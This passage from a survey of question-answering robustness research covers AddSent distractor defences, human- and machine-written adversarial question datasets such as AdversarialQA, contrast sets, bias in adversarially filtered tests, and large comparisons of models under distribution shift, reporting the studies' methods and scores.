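Miller and colleagues found a slope of 1.51 between SQuAD and AddSent scores across the leaderboard. Multiplying each design's SQuAD change by 1.51 predicts how much its AddSent score would change if the design only made the system stronger or weaker overall.

| Change | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddSent change predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
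| Sentence selection, DCN+ | −3.9 | +4.0 | +7.1 | −5.9 | +13.0 |
| Sentence selection, S-Reader | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −1.8 | +2.6 |
| WordNet connections, KAR | +4.2 | +9.1 | +7.8 | +6.3 | +1.5 |
| QAInfomax, BERT | +0.1 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| Sub-part alignment, BERT | −3.1 | +2.4 | +4.0 | −4.7 | +8.7 |

KAR's connections mainly made the system stronger overall. Alignment and, for DCN+, sentence selection had a more specific effect, raising accuracy under attack but lowering it otherwise. QAInfomax also rose above the trend, by a smaller amount and without losing ordinary accuracy.

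Like effective robustness, the last column favors designs that lose accuracy on SQuAD, and more than half of alignment's 8.7 points come from that loss. The trend also describes differences between whole systems, so a change to one system may not follow it. The raw gains under attack are a better guide to usefulness, and by that measure none of the designs comes close to removing the gap. Even alignment scores only 47.1 on AddSent passages with a distractor, 38 points below its SQuAD score.

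### Why BERT doesn't settle the question

BERT consists mostly of layers that compare every word with every other word, and it does far better on AddSent than most systems of 2017. This is consistent with Jia and Liang's guess but doesn't confirm it, because BERT differs from those systems in at least three ways. It has a different architecture, it is much larger, and it learned from a large amount of general text before training on SQuAD. That text included English Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. One or more of these differences could explain the higher score.

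Model size probably affects accuracy on AddSent. Yeh and Chen's BERT, the smaller of the two standard versions, scored 51.0, while the larger version in Miller and colleagues' collection scored 61.3. Both versions have the same basic design and learned from the same kind of general text, although different teams trained them on SQuAD.

BERT's architecture also isn't necessary for a fairly high score. The improved Mnemonic Reader, which uses older recurrent layers, scored 58.5 on AddSent, 7.5 points above the smaller BERT, despite a slightly lower SQuAD score. It also used ELMo, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either. A clean test would compare different architectures of the same size trained on the same text, or one architecture trained with and without general text. Researchers ran larger controlled comparisons of architectures in 2022.

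### Designs built for a known attack

All four teams knew how AddSent works before they published. Their systems were trained only on SQuAD, so they could not memorize AddSent's distractors, but the designers could still choose features and settings that suit this attack. Chen and Durrett say they arrived at their strict rule about names by examining AddSent and AddOneSent, where swapped names cause most of the mistakes. They also complain that earlier defenses often fix only one type of error.

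Only Chen and Durrett report a check with a different attack, universal triggers. These are short ungrammatical strings that push a system toward a particular answer regardless of the rest of the passage.

| Question type | Drop in F1, BERT | Drop in F1, sub-part alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Why | 16.8 | 3.8 |
| When | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Where | 8.3 | 2.2 |

The alignment system lost less than BERT on all four types and finished ahead on each, although it had started behind. This is good evidence that it learned more than how to avoid AddSent's sentences. However, Chen and Durrett took the triggers from an existing collection and did not search for new ones against their own system. A new search might find more harmful triggers, since AddAny's strings of words did much less damage to systems they did not target.

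They also tested the system on four other datasets without further training. It beat BERT by 13.1 points on questions about textbooks, by 2.1 on Google searches and by 1.0 on biomedical questions, and trailed by 0.4 on news. Apart from the textbook result, these differences are small, but the system had scored 3.3 points below BERT on comparable SQuAD questions.

There is less evidence for the other designs. Wang and Jiang report scores only for AddSent and AddOneSent, as do Yeh and Chen. Min and colleagues tested sentence selection on longer documents, where it kept or slightly improved accuracy and saved time. However, they retrained the system for each dataset, and the documents were not designed to mislead it.

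None of the four teams built an attack against its own design. Chen and Durrett's error analysis suggests a way to attack theirs, because their system matches names fairly well but actions poorly. In one example, it paired "Luther's 95 Theses" with "Jeff Dean" because it had confidently matched two verbs. A distractor that kept every name in the question and changed only the action would satisfy the strict rule about names and exploit that weakness.

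## Questions written by people to defeat a model, 2020 to 2021

AddSent builds every distractor by the same steps, so it can't target a weakness that its designers didn't foresee, such as a system that checks names but not actions. A person who can see a model's answers can look for such weaknesses and try another approach when one fails. In 2020 and 2021, several groups asked people to write questions that a particular model would get wrong. The writers added nothing to the passages, so the difficulty had to come from the questions. Wallace and Boyd-Graber had already tried this in *Trick Me If You Can* with trivia questions, which were easy for human players but not for automatic systems.

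### Writing against a live model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions on passages from SQuAD. A crowdworker reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then answers the same question. The question can enter the dataset only if the model's answer has an F1 of 40 or less against the worker's. If the F1 is higher, the worker has to try again. The threshold is low so that "New York City" still counts as correct when the worker highlighted "New York".

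People wrote questions to defeat three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, which scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 on SQuAD's development set. They produced 12,000 questions for each model, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. The three sets are each named after the model they were written to defeat and are together called AdversarialQA.

The writers soon moved away from questions that a system can answer by matching words. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57 questions in a sample of 100 from SQuAD, and for 8 in a sample from the BiDAF set. The longest phrase shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Writers also asked for fewer dates, names and numbers, which systems can often find by answer type alone. Nobody had told them about the research on shortcuts, although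 the instructions advised against reusing words from the passage.

### Whether people can answer the questions

A worker can also beat a model by writing a confusing question or highlighting the wrong answer. Bartolo and colleagues therefore asked three other people each development and test question, and kept a question only if at least one gave the original answer. They measured human accuracy by scoring the answer of one of the three, picked at random.

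| Set | Attempts that beat the model | Questions kept | Human F1 on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

Keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong raises the share of bad questions. The checkers rejected about 17% of the RoBERTa set, but if every bad question beat the model, the rejected questions would be only about 8% of everything the workers wrote. The training questions did not go through the same check, so a similar share of them may be bad.

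People find these questions harder than SQuAD's, and the human scores may still be too high. A question was kept only if at least one checker agreed with the writer, so a randomly chosen checker gets at least a third of the answers exactly right. Some of the rejected questions may also have been valid but difficult. A model's score on the RoBERTa set is best compared with a human score of about 74, not with 100.

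### What a SQuAD score predicts

Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each model on SQuAD and tested them on all three sets. The SQuAD scores are lower than usual because the researchers counted only one reference answer per question.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
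| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

A large difference on SQuAD still predicts which model does better on the adversarial sets. BiDAF trails BERT and RoBERTa by at least 16 points on SQuAD and comes last on every adversarial set. BERT and RoBERTa are almost level on SQuAD, though RoBERTa was 3.3 points ahead under the usual scoring, which accepts several reference answers. RoBERTa leads by 7.6 points on the questions written to defeat BERT but trails by 2.2 on those written to defeat RoBERTa. Neither SQuAD comparison could have predicted both results, because the order of the two models depends on which one the question writers were trying to beat.

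The gap depends even more on which model the questions were written to defeat. RoBERTa scores 22.0 points lower on the BiDAF set than on SQuAD, 42.8 lower on the BERT set and 59.6 lower on the RoBERTa set. A single figure for RoBERTa's adversarial accuracy would therefore mean little unless it were reported with the name of the targeted model.

### Training on the three sets

To find out whether models can learn from such questions, Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from each set. For comparison, they also trained models on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages.

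| Model | Training questions | SQuAD F1 | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
| BERT | BiDAF set | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| BERT | BERT set | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 |
| BERT | RoBERTa set | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
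| RoBERTa | RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

The questions written against the weakest model were the most useful for training. Training on them raised RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa set by 17.8 points, almost as much as training on that set did. It lowered RoBERTa's SQuAD score by only 2.8 points, compared with 10.7 points for training on the RoBERTa set. Much of what a model learns from questions that defeat one model evidently applies to questions that defeat another, so the improvement can't come only from learning the quirks of a single model.

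BiDAF learned very little from these questions. Training on the BiDAF set gave it a score of 11.6 on that set, less than the 15.7 it got from SQuAD training, and reduced its SQuAD score from 54.3 to 20.9. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, BiDAF was not pretrained on large amounts of general text, and 10,000 difficult questions may be too few for a network without that pretraining.

Scores on ordinary questions no longer fell when the new questions were added to the full SQuAD training set. With all three sets added, BERT scored 87.2 on SQuAD, 0.3 points more than with SQuAD alone, but its score on the harder RoBERTa set nearly doubled, from 28.9 to 54.2. The SQuAD score barely reflected this improvement.

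The evidence from other datasets is mixed. Training on the BiDAF set instead of SQuAD raised RoBERTa's score by 16.0 points on DROP, a dataset that often requires comparing or counting things in a passage. But DROP resembles the training data, because BiDAF was also used to reject easy questions when DROP was built. On Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to defeat a model, the same training raised RoBERTa's score by 4.1 points, while training on the RoBERTa set lowered it by 1.2.

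### Assigning writers at random

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing against a model. SQuAD's questions came from different workers several years earlier, with different pay and instructions. Bartolo and colleagues screened their writers by hand and told them that each question should have only one answer. A model trained on the new questions might do better because the writers were more careful:

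$$\text{observed difference} = \text{effect of the opponent} + \text{difference between the writers}$$

If researchers assign writers at random, the last term is zero on average. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Their experiment took seven months, cost about $50,000 and involved 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned each writer to write against BERT, against ELECTRA or without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

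Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to beat a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. Writers could also submit questions that the model answered correctly, so Kaushik and colleagues could separate the effect of trying to beat a model from the effect of keeping only the successful attempts.

They built three training sets for each opponent. For each passage, the first set contained the *k* questions, out of five, that had beaten the model. The second contained *k* questions drawn at random from all those the same group had written about the passage, and the third contained *k* questions about it from the group that wrote without a model. The three sets therefore had the same passages and the same number of questions, about 11,300 each when the opponent was BERT and 14,600 when it was ELECTRA.

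They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on these sets, ten times each, and tested them on AdversarialQA and twelve other datasets. The pattern is clearest in RoBERTa's results with BERT as the opponent.

| Test | No opponent | Opponent, random draw | Opponent, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa set | 23.4 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| BERT set | 32.1 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| BiDAF set | 55.0 | 63.4 | 61.9 |
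| DROP | 38.9 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| SQuAD | 82.2 | 81.4 | 77.6 |
| NewsQA | 61.9 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| Average of the twelve other datasets | 57.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 |

The ordinary questions gave better results on most datasets other than AdversarialQA, where the adversarial questions gave better results. The ordinary questions gave better results than the random draw on nine of the twelve datasets for RoBERTa, ten for ELECTRA and eleven for BERT. DROP was an exception for all three models, as expected given how its creators collected it.

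Even the advantage on AdversarialQA depended on the model. BERT scored only 1.7 points higher with the random draw than with ordinary questions on the RoBERTa set, and no higher on the BiDAF set. Questions written to defeat ELECTRA gave ELECTRA no advantage over ordinary ones.

The writers' choice of questions may explain why models trained on adversarial data did worse on ordinary tests. Of the development questions that beat BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had a reason to stop asking for them. A model trained on the writers' successes is therefore trained on fewer questions of a kind that is common elsewhere. RoBERTa did better on all twelve datasets when trained on the random draw than when trained on successes alone, which suggests that discarding the failed attempts narrows the training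 data further.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that an opponent changes the training data in ways that help on similar tests and often hurt on others, but it doesn't remove every source of bias. The researchers discarded all the work of writers who made too many errors, and if this happened more often in one group than another, the groups would no longer be fully comparable. They also chose passages on which the opponent had lost at least once, so the results may not apply to passages that are easy for models.

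Comparing equal numbers of questions also favors the adversarial method in one respect. Adversarial questions cost more, so researchers could have bought a larger set of ordinary questions for the same money.

### Generating adversarial questions automatically

Training a program to imitate the writers can reduce the cost. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a follow-up to AdversarialQA by Bartolo and other researchers, describes a four-step pipeline.

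The first step selects passages, mainly from SQuAD's training set. The second finds phrases that could be answers. A network represents each word *i* as a possible start by a list of numbers *s<sub>i</sub>*, and each word *j* as a possible end by another list *e<sub>j</sub>*. It then gives every span a probability of being a suitable answer:

$$p(i,j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i \cdot e_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

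Here *d* is the length of each list, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Because each span has its own probability, the network can choose overlapping answers, such as "2016" and "February 7, 2016".

In the third step, the language model BART generates a question for each answer. One passage lists actors who played the Master, a character in a television series. When trained on SQuAD questions, BART generated a question about who portrayed the Master in a 2007 episode that the passage names. When trained on AdversarialQA, it generated "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?", which requires a comparison. The final version was trained on both kinds of question.

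The fourth step removes or corrects bad examples. Six question-answering models answer each generated question. If at least five agree with the intended answer, the example stays as it is. If fewer than five do, but at least two models agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. The pipeline discards the rest. This step raised the score on the RoBERTa set from about 32 to 46 for a model trained only on generated questions.

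The researchers trained RoBERTa on 314,811 generated questions, then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They also trained another version with an additional 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages. To see how often people could still fool the models, they randomly assigned new crowdworkers to one of four versions and paid a bonus for each valid question that the model got wrong. An expert checked all these questions.

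| Training data | BiDAF set F1 | BERT set F1 | RoBERTa set F1 | Fooled by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| With AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| With generated questions on SQuAD passages | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| With generated questions on more passages | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The generated questions about SQuAD passages added 2.1, 3.5 and 4.9 points on the three sets and halved the rate at which people fooled the model. That rate is an average over writers, so that a few prolific people don't dominate it. If writer *i* submits *n<sub>i</sub>* questions and *m<sub>i</sub>* of them validly fool the model, the average for *N* writers is

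$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{n_i}$$

Counting all questions equally gives a similar drop, from 15.5% to 6.7%. Each model answered 700 to 820 questions from 30 to 40 writers, so the difference between 8.8% and 12.3% could easily be due to chance. The drop from 17.6% to 8.8% is harder to explain by chance.

The scores on the three sets did not predict these live results well. Adding AdversarialQA to the training data doubled the score on the RoBERTa set, but people fooled the model only slightly less often. Adding the generated questions then raised the score on the same set by 4.9 points and halved the rate at which people fooled the model. The RoBERTa set contains questions chosen because a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD had failed them, so another RoBERTa with the same training starts with an unusually low score there. Much of its later gain may come from questions that were particularly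 hard for one version of RoBERTa.

The generated questions also improved scores on nine of the twelve datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used. This doesn't contradict their result, because the new comparison didn't include an equal number of generated questions in the style of SQuAD. Style did matter in a smaller test that used only generated questions for training. RoBERTa scored 33.3 on the RoBERTa set after training on questions modeled on AdversarialQA, and 22.3 after training on the same number modeled on SQuAD. But part of the final improvement may still come from having more questions.

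### Small edits that change the answer

Kaushik and colleagues suggested that writers edit existing questions instead of inventing new ones, which would keep the mixture of questions closer to the original. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had already used expert edits for testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Each of their contrast sets is a group of slightly altered versions of one test example, usually with a different correct answer.

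One passage says that the athlete Deion Sanders took part in the 1992 World Series. The original question asks whether he ever won a World Series, and the answer is no. Changing "win" to "play in" makes the answer yes. Because this edit reverses the answer by changing one phrase, it tests directly for overstability, unlike a distractor, which changes the passage but not the answer.

Gardner and colleagues measure whether a model gets a whole group right. If *C*(*x*) contains the original example *x* and its edited versions, and *N* is the number of groups, then

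$$\text{consistency}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y' \text{ for every } (x',y') \in C(x)\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model answers every version correctly and 0 otherwise. For DROP, Quoref and ROPES, an answer counts as correct if its F1 is above 80.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets, including five for reading comprehension. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic on facts in a passage. Quoref tests whether a system can tell whom a pronoun refers to, and ROPES tests whether it can apply a cause described in one text to a new situation. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and MC-TACO has questions about the timing of everyday events.

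| Dataset | Model | Original score | Score on edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The models scored 15 to 26 points lower on the edited examples, even though nobody had designed the edits to defeat them. On DROP, the score was lowest, at 47.3, for edits that reordered events, compared with 67.5 for edits that added a step of reasoning. Gardner and colleagues answered some of the questions themselves, with nobody answering their own edits. The researchers' scores fell by 6.8 points on Quoref and 3.0 on ROPES, so greater difficulty explains only part of the models' drop.

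Consistency is never higher than accuracy on the hardest version. Larger groups give a model more chances to fail, as extra distractors do in AddSent. BoolQ has nearly five edits per original question and DROP has about one and a half, so their consistency scores are not directly comparable.

RoBERTa's consistency of 59.0% on BoolQ is high for groups of that size. If its mistakes were independent, its accuracy would imply a consistency of about 17%. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in certain groups, leaving many others with none. On ROPES, which has one edit per question, independent mistakes would give about 16%, close to the observed 17.6%, so a correct answer to the original question there is a weak predictor of a correct answer to the edited one.

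None of these contrast sets uses SQuAD. The results show that an ordinary test score can overstate how well a model handles small edits to the test examples. But each dataset has results for only one model, so they don't show whether models that do better on the original questions also do better on the edited ones.

### Whether the opponent biases the test

Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept models out of the editing process because they thought an opponent would bias the examples toward its own failures. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent fails a question and *r* the probability that another model fails it. Suppose that the two models' mistakes are independent once the question is fixed. If the test keeps only questions that the opponent fails, the other model's expected failure rate is

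$$\frac{E[qr]}{E[q]} = E[r] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q,r)}{E[q]}$$

*E* is the average over all the questions people wrote, before any selection. The covariance is positive when both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Part of that overlap is fair, since some questions are hard for every model. But two models may also share weaknesses because they have similar designs or were trained on the same text. The test then penalizes models similar to the opponent more than other models of equal ability.

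Accuracy falls most for the model used as the opponent. Bartolo and colleagues' original models had an exact-match score of zero on the questions written to defeat them, because the researchers rejected every question the model answered correctly. New copies with the same design and training data but a different random seed got between 12% and 19% exactly right, so some of the original failures were specific to one training run.

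BERT's and RoBERTa's scores on each other's sets give a rough estimate of how much a design suffers from its own test. Suppose that RoBERTa is really *L* points better on such questions and that each model loses an extra δ points on its own set. RoBERTa's leads on the BERT and RoBERTa sets are then

$$L + \delta = 7.6, \qquad L - \delta = -2.2$$

so *L* is 2.7 and δ is 4.9. The BiDAF set, where neither model was the opponent, gives RoBERTa a similar lead of 3.8 points. The estimate is uncertain, partly because BERT's retrained copies scored 29.4 on the BERT set in another of the paper's experiments, not 35.9. Using the lower figure raises δ to about 8. Either way, the bias is large enough to reverse the order of two similar models but far too small to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

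Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this bias with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Collecting human-written questions against every model would have been expensive, so they mainly filtered four existing datasets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on everyday reasoning. For each model they filtered against, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right.

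Filtering with stronger opponents left examples that were harder for nearly every model, but it made the rankings unstable. On one dataset where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest opponent. With scores that close together, a few examples can change the order. No model rose in the rankings when the filter used its own base model, and all fell several places except the weakest, which had little room to fall.

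Filtering also favored examples that human annotators had disagreed on. Some of these may be difficult, but others are ambiguous or mislabeled, so the models' ranking could depend on the least reliable part of the data.

Phang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they tested SQuAD-trained models on AdversarialQA. All the models scored lower on questions written to defeat a stronger model, and the targeted models' scores seemed to drop slightly more than the others'. The researchers caution that they tested only two of the targeted models, BERT and RoBERTa. Automatic filtering also differs from human writing, so the large changes in rank found with filtering may not occur with questions written by people.

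In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, a RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions scored 88.9 on new ordinary questions, 83.6 on a random draw of questions written against BERT, and 65.3 on those that BERT had answered wrongly. Writing against BERT lowered the score by 5.3 points and keeping only the successful questions lowered it by another 18.3, so most of the gap came from selection.

Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the opponent's score. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models together as the opponent, so that a question would be less likely to enter the test just because one model happened to get it wrong. Neither remedy removes the weaknesses that all the chosen models share, some of which an adversarial test is supposed to find.

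## More than 350 models compared across sixteen datasets, 2022

Testing a wide range of models, as Phang and colleagues advise, also lets researchers study which features of a model affect how well its SQuAD score carries over to other data. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) made the largest comparison of this kind, testing more than 350 models on SQuAD and fifteen other datasets.

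The results cover only natural distribution shifts. Among the fifteen datasets, DROP is the closest to an adversarial test, because its creators used BiDAF to reject easy questions.

### The baseline and the methods

Four of the fifteen datasets are Miller and colleagues' new test sets. The other eleven come from a 2019 competition and include questions about news stories, film plots, school textbooks and medical articles. The models have between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All had been trained on general text before Awadalla and colleagues adapted them to question answering in several ways, using either SQuAD examples or no examples.

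They drew a trend line through the models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the whole SQuAD training set. A model's effective robustness is its height above this line.

| Method of adaptation | What changes in the model | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a span head | All parameters, plus a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends | On the line, by definition |
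| The same, with RXF or FreeLB | As above, with small disturbances to the input during training | On the line |
| The same, with 16 to 1,024 examples | As above | Close to the line |
| Prompt fine-tuning with 16 to 1,024 examples | Existing parameters only; the model learns to write the answer | Above the line |
| In-context learning | Nothing; the input includes one or four worked examples | Well above the line |
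| Zero-shot use | Nothing; the input has only the passage and question | Well above the line |

### Architecture and size

The comparison included three kinds of network. An encoder, such as BERT, represents each word using the words on both sides of it. A decoder, such as GPT-2, works from left to right and predicts the next word. An encoder-decoder, such as T5, encodes the whole input and then generates an answer. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned all three kinds with a span head, the models fell on one line when plotted.

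The researchers compared models of different sizes within the BERT and GPT-2 families, where the design and pretraining text stay the same. Effective robustness was not strongly related to the number of parameters. Larger models scored higher on the other datasets, but only by about as much as their SQuAD scores predicted.

RXF and FreeLB were designed to make models more robust, but neither produced a visible improvement. Methods that train only a small part of the network also made no noticeable difference, although earlier work had suggested that freezing most of the parameters might preserve robustness. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to have hidden a large effect, because six copies of RoBERTa with different starting values and data orders had nearly the same average effective robustness.

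### Less training on SQuAD

The best model on SQuAD was fully fine-tuned and scored more than 10 points higher there than the best in-context model, but the two had about the same average on the other datasets. A 10-point lead on SQuAD can therefore disappear on other datasets, although a similar lead between two fully fine-tuned models usually carries over.

This pair doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because researchers mainly use in-context learning with very large models that are expensive to train further. A cleaner comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the number of examples. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the SQuAD examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness fell.

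That fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models got worse at anything. Let *x* be the SQuAD score, *y* the average score elsewhere and *b* the slope of the trend line near *x*. For small changes, the change in effective robustness is

$$\Delta\rho \approx \Delta y - b\,\Delta x$$

Suppose that extra training adds 10 points on SQuAD and 4 points elsewhere, and that *b* is 0.8. Effective robustness falls by 4 points, although the model scores higher on both. Someone choosing a model for medical questions would still prefer the version with more training, but the SQuAD score would be a less reliable guide to how much better it was.

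Awadalla and colleagues attribute the decline to specialization. Some of what a model learns from SQuAD helps only on SQuAD, perhaps including its annotators' habits about where an answer should begin and end. A model given 16 examples has little chance to learn such habits, but it also has less chance to learn shortcuts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Prompt fine-tuning probably retains more of what the model learned from general text because it adds no new layer, but the evidence is clearer for small training sets than for full ones. Awadalla and colleagues describe prompt fine-tuning in general as more robust, but they list only the version with few examples among the exceptions to the main trend. The two strongest cases, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were also the two largest models in that group, so size or architecture may have contributed.

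The results differed between datasets in ways the averages don't show. On new Wikipedia articles, all the models scored almost as high as on SQuAD, so no method could help much. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with web search results, most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage. GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT were the exceptions.

Shortened passages may have contributed to the SearchQA result. For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or parts of words). SQuAD passages average 137 tokens in the competition's data, but SearchQA passages average 749, so the cut must often have removed the answer. If this lowered the scores, they understate the robustness of in-context models on SearchQA and other datasets with long passages.

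### Training on six datasets

The 2019 competition tested whether more varied training data helps. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) gave every team the same six question-answering datasets to train on, including SQuAD, and tested the systems on twelve others. The teams could use development examples from six of the twelve but didn't know what the other six were.

The best system averaged 72.5 on the twelve datasets, compared with 61.8 for the organizers' BERT-Large baseline. Across the eleven systems with published averages, including two baselines, scores on the six training datasets predicted these averages almost perfectly (Pearson's *r* is about 0.99 and the slope is about 1.3). The competition produced much better systems, but nearly all of them improved on familiar and unfamiliar datasets together.

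Miller and colleagues ran several of the competition's systems on their own test sets. One, Delphi, scored well above the trend for SQuAD-trained systems, but many others showed little or no extra robustness. The exact-match scores can be used to compare systems with related pretrained models.

| System | Question-answering data | SQuAD EM | Reddit EM | Amazon EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (XLNet) | Six datasets | 89.6 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
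| XLNET-123 | SQuAD | 89.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | Six datasets | 87.1 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| BERT-Large + Adv. Train | Six datasets | 80.1 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| BERT-Large baseline | SQuAD | 86.6 | 68.9 | 66.6 |

Delphi and XLNET-123 tie on SQuAD, but Delphi leads by 4.1 points on Reddit posts and 3.5 on Amazon reviews. BERT-cased-whole-word scores about 3 points higher than the SQuAD-trained BERT on both of these datasets, although their SQuAD scores are nearly the same.

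Extra datasets did not help the fourth system, a BERT-Large trained to hide which of the six datasets a question came from. Its designers hoped that features common to all six would generalize better. The system scores 6.5 points below the SQuAD-trained BERT-Large on SQuAD. For a gap of that size, the leaderboard trend predicts deficits of 6.8 points on Reddit and 7.7 on Amazon. The actual deficits are 6.7 and 6.8, close to the trend.

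### What may lie behind Delphi's result

Delphi differed from XLNET-123 in more than the number of datasets. Longpre, Lu and colleagues credit much of Delphi's success to how they handled long passages (*An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, 2019). Like other teams, they divided these passages into overlapping segments, and 47.3% of the segments in the training data contained no answer. Teams usually discarded such segments in training, although a system still has to process them when it answers a test question.

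Longpre and colleagues kept these segments and trained the network to indicate that they contained no answer. At test time, the system had to choose an answer from the passage. Keeping the segments raised the smaller version of XLNet's average F1 on unfamiliar datasets from 59.6 to 61.2. For BERT, the gain was only 0.6 points.

The procedure closely resembles Tran and colleagues' experiment, in which training on SQuAD 2.0 made models more resistant to distractors when they were forced to answer, so Delphi might also do well under AddSent. However, Miller and colleagues' adversarial results include none of the competition's systems.

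Longpre and colleagues also tried varying the data by translating questions and passages into German and back to reword them, but this method did not help. With the large XLNet, the best average on unfamiliar datasets was 68.1 without the rewordings and between 65.6 and 67.5 with them. The researchers suspected that the model already handled such variations in wording and that six datasets supplied enough variety.

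The choice of datasets also mattered more than their size. When Longpre and colleagues trained BERT on one dataset at a time, SQuAD gave the best average exact-match score across the other tests. SearchQA had more questions than SQuAD but gave relatively poor results on every dataset except itself.

Delphi's competition score probably owes more to its pretrained model, XLNet, than to its treatment of the data. Another XLNet system averaged 70.5 on the twelve test datasets, only 0.3 points below Delphi, while the BERT-Large baseline trailed both by about 9 points. Fisch and colleagues also trained that baseline further on development examples from each of six target datasets, but this closed only 4.6 points of an 11.5-point gap to the winning system, which combined XLNet with another pretrained model, ERNIE 2.0.

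### Models that need fewer examples

If training on SQuAD makes a model more specialized, a model that needs fewer SQuAD examples might generalize better. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on question answering, sentiment analysis and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They call a model more sample-efficient if it reaches a given in-distribution score with fewer training examples.

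They trained models on samples of different sizes and compared them at equal ordinary scores. If *n<sub>M</sub>*(*s*) is the number of examples that model *M* needs to reach a score of *s*, and *r<sub>M</sub>*(*s*) is its score on other datasets at that point, the question is whether

$$n_A(s) < n_B(s) \quad\text{implies}\quad r_A(s) > r_B(s)$$

Liu and colleagues compared BERT models with 2 to 24 layers on extractive question answering, training them on either SQuAD or Natural Questions. The larger models needed fewer training examples, but they scored about the same on other datasets, on average, as smaller models with the same in-distribution score. This result, reached by a different method, supports Awadalla and colleagues' finding on model size.

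They then compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens of general text. More pretraining text also reduced the number of examples needed but didn't change average robustness. It did make models trained on SQuAD more robust on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

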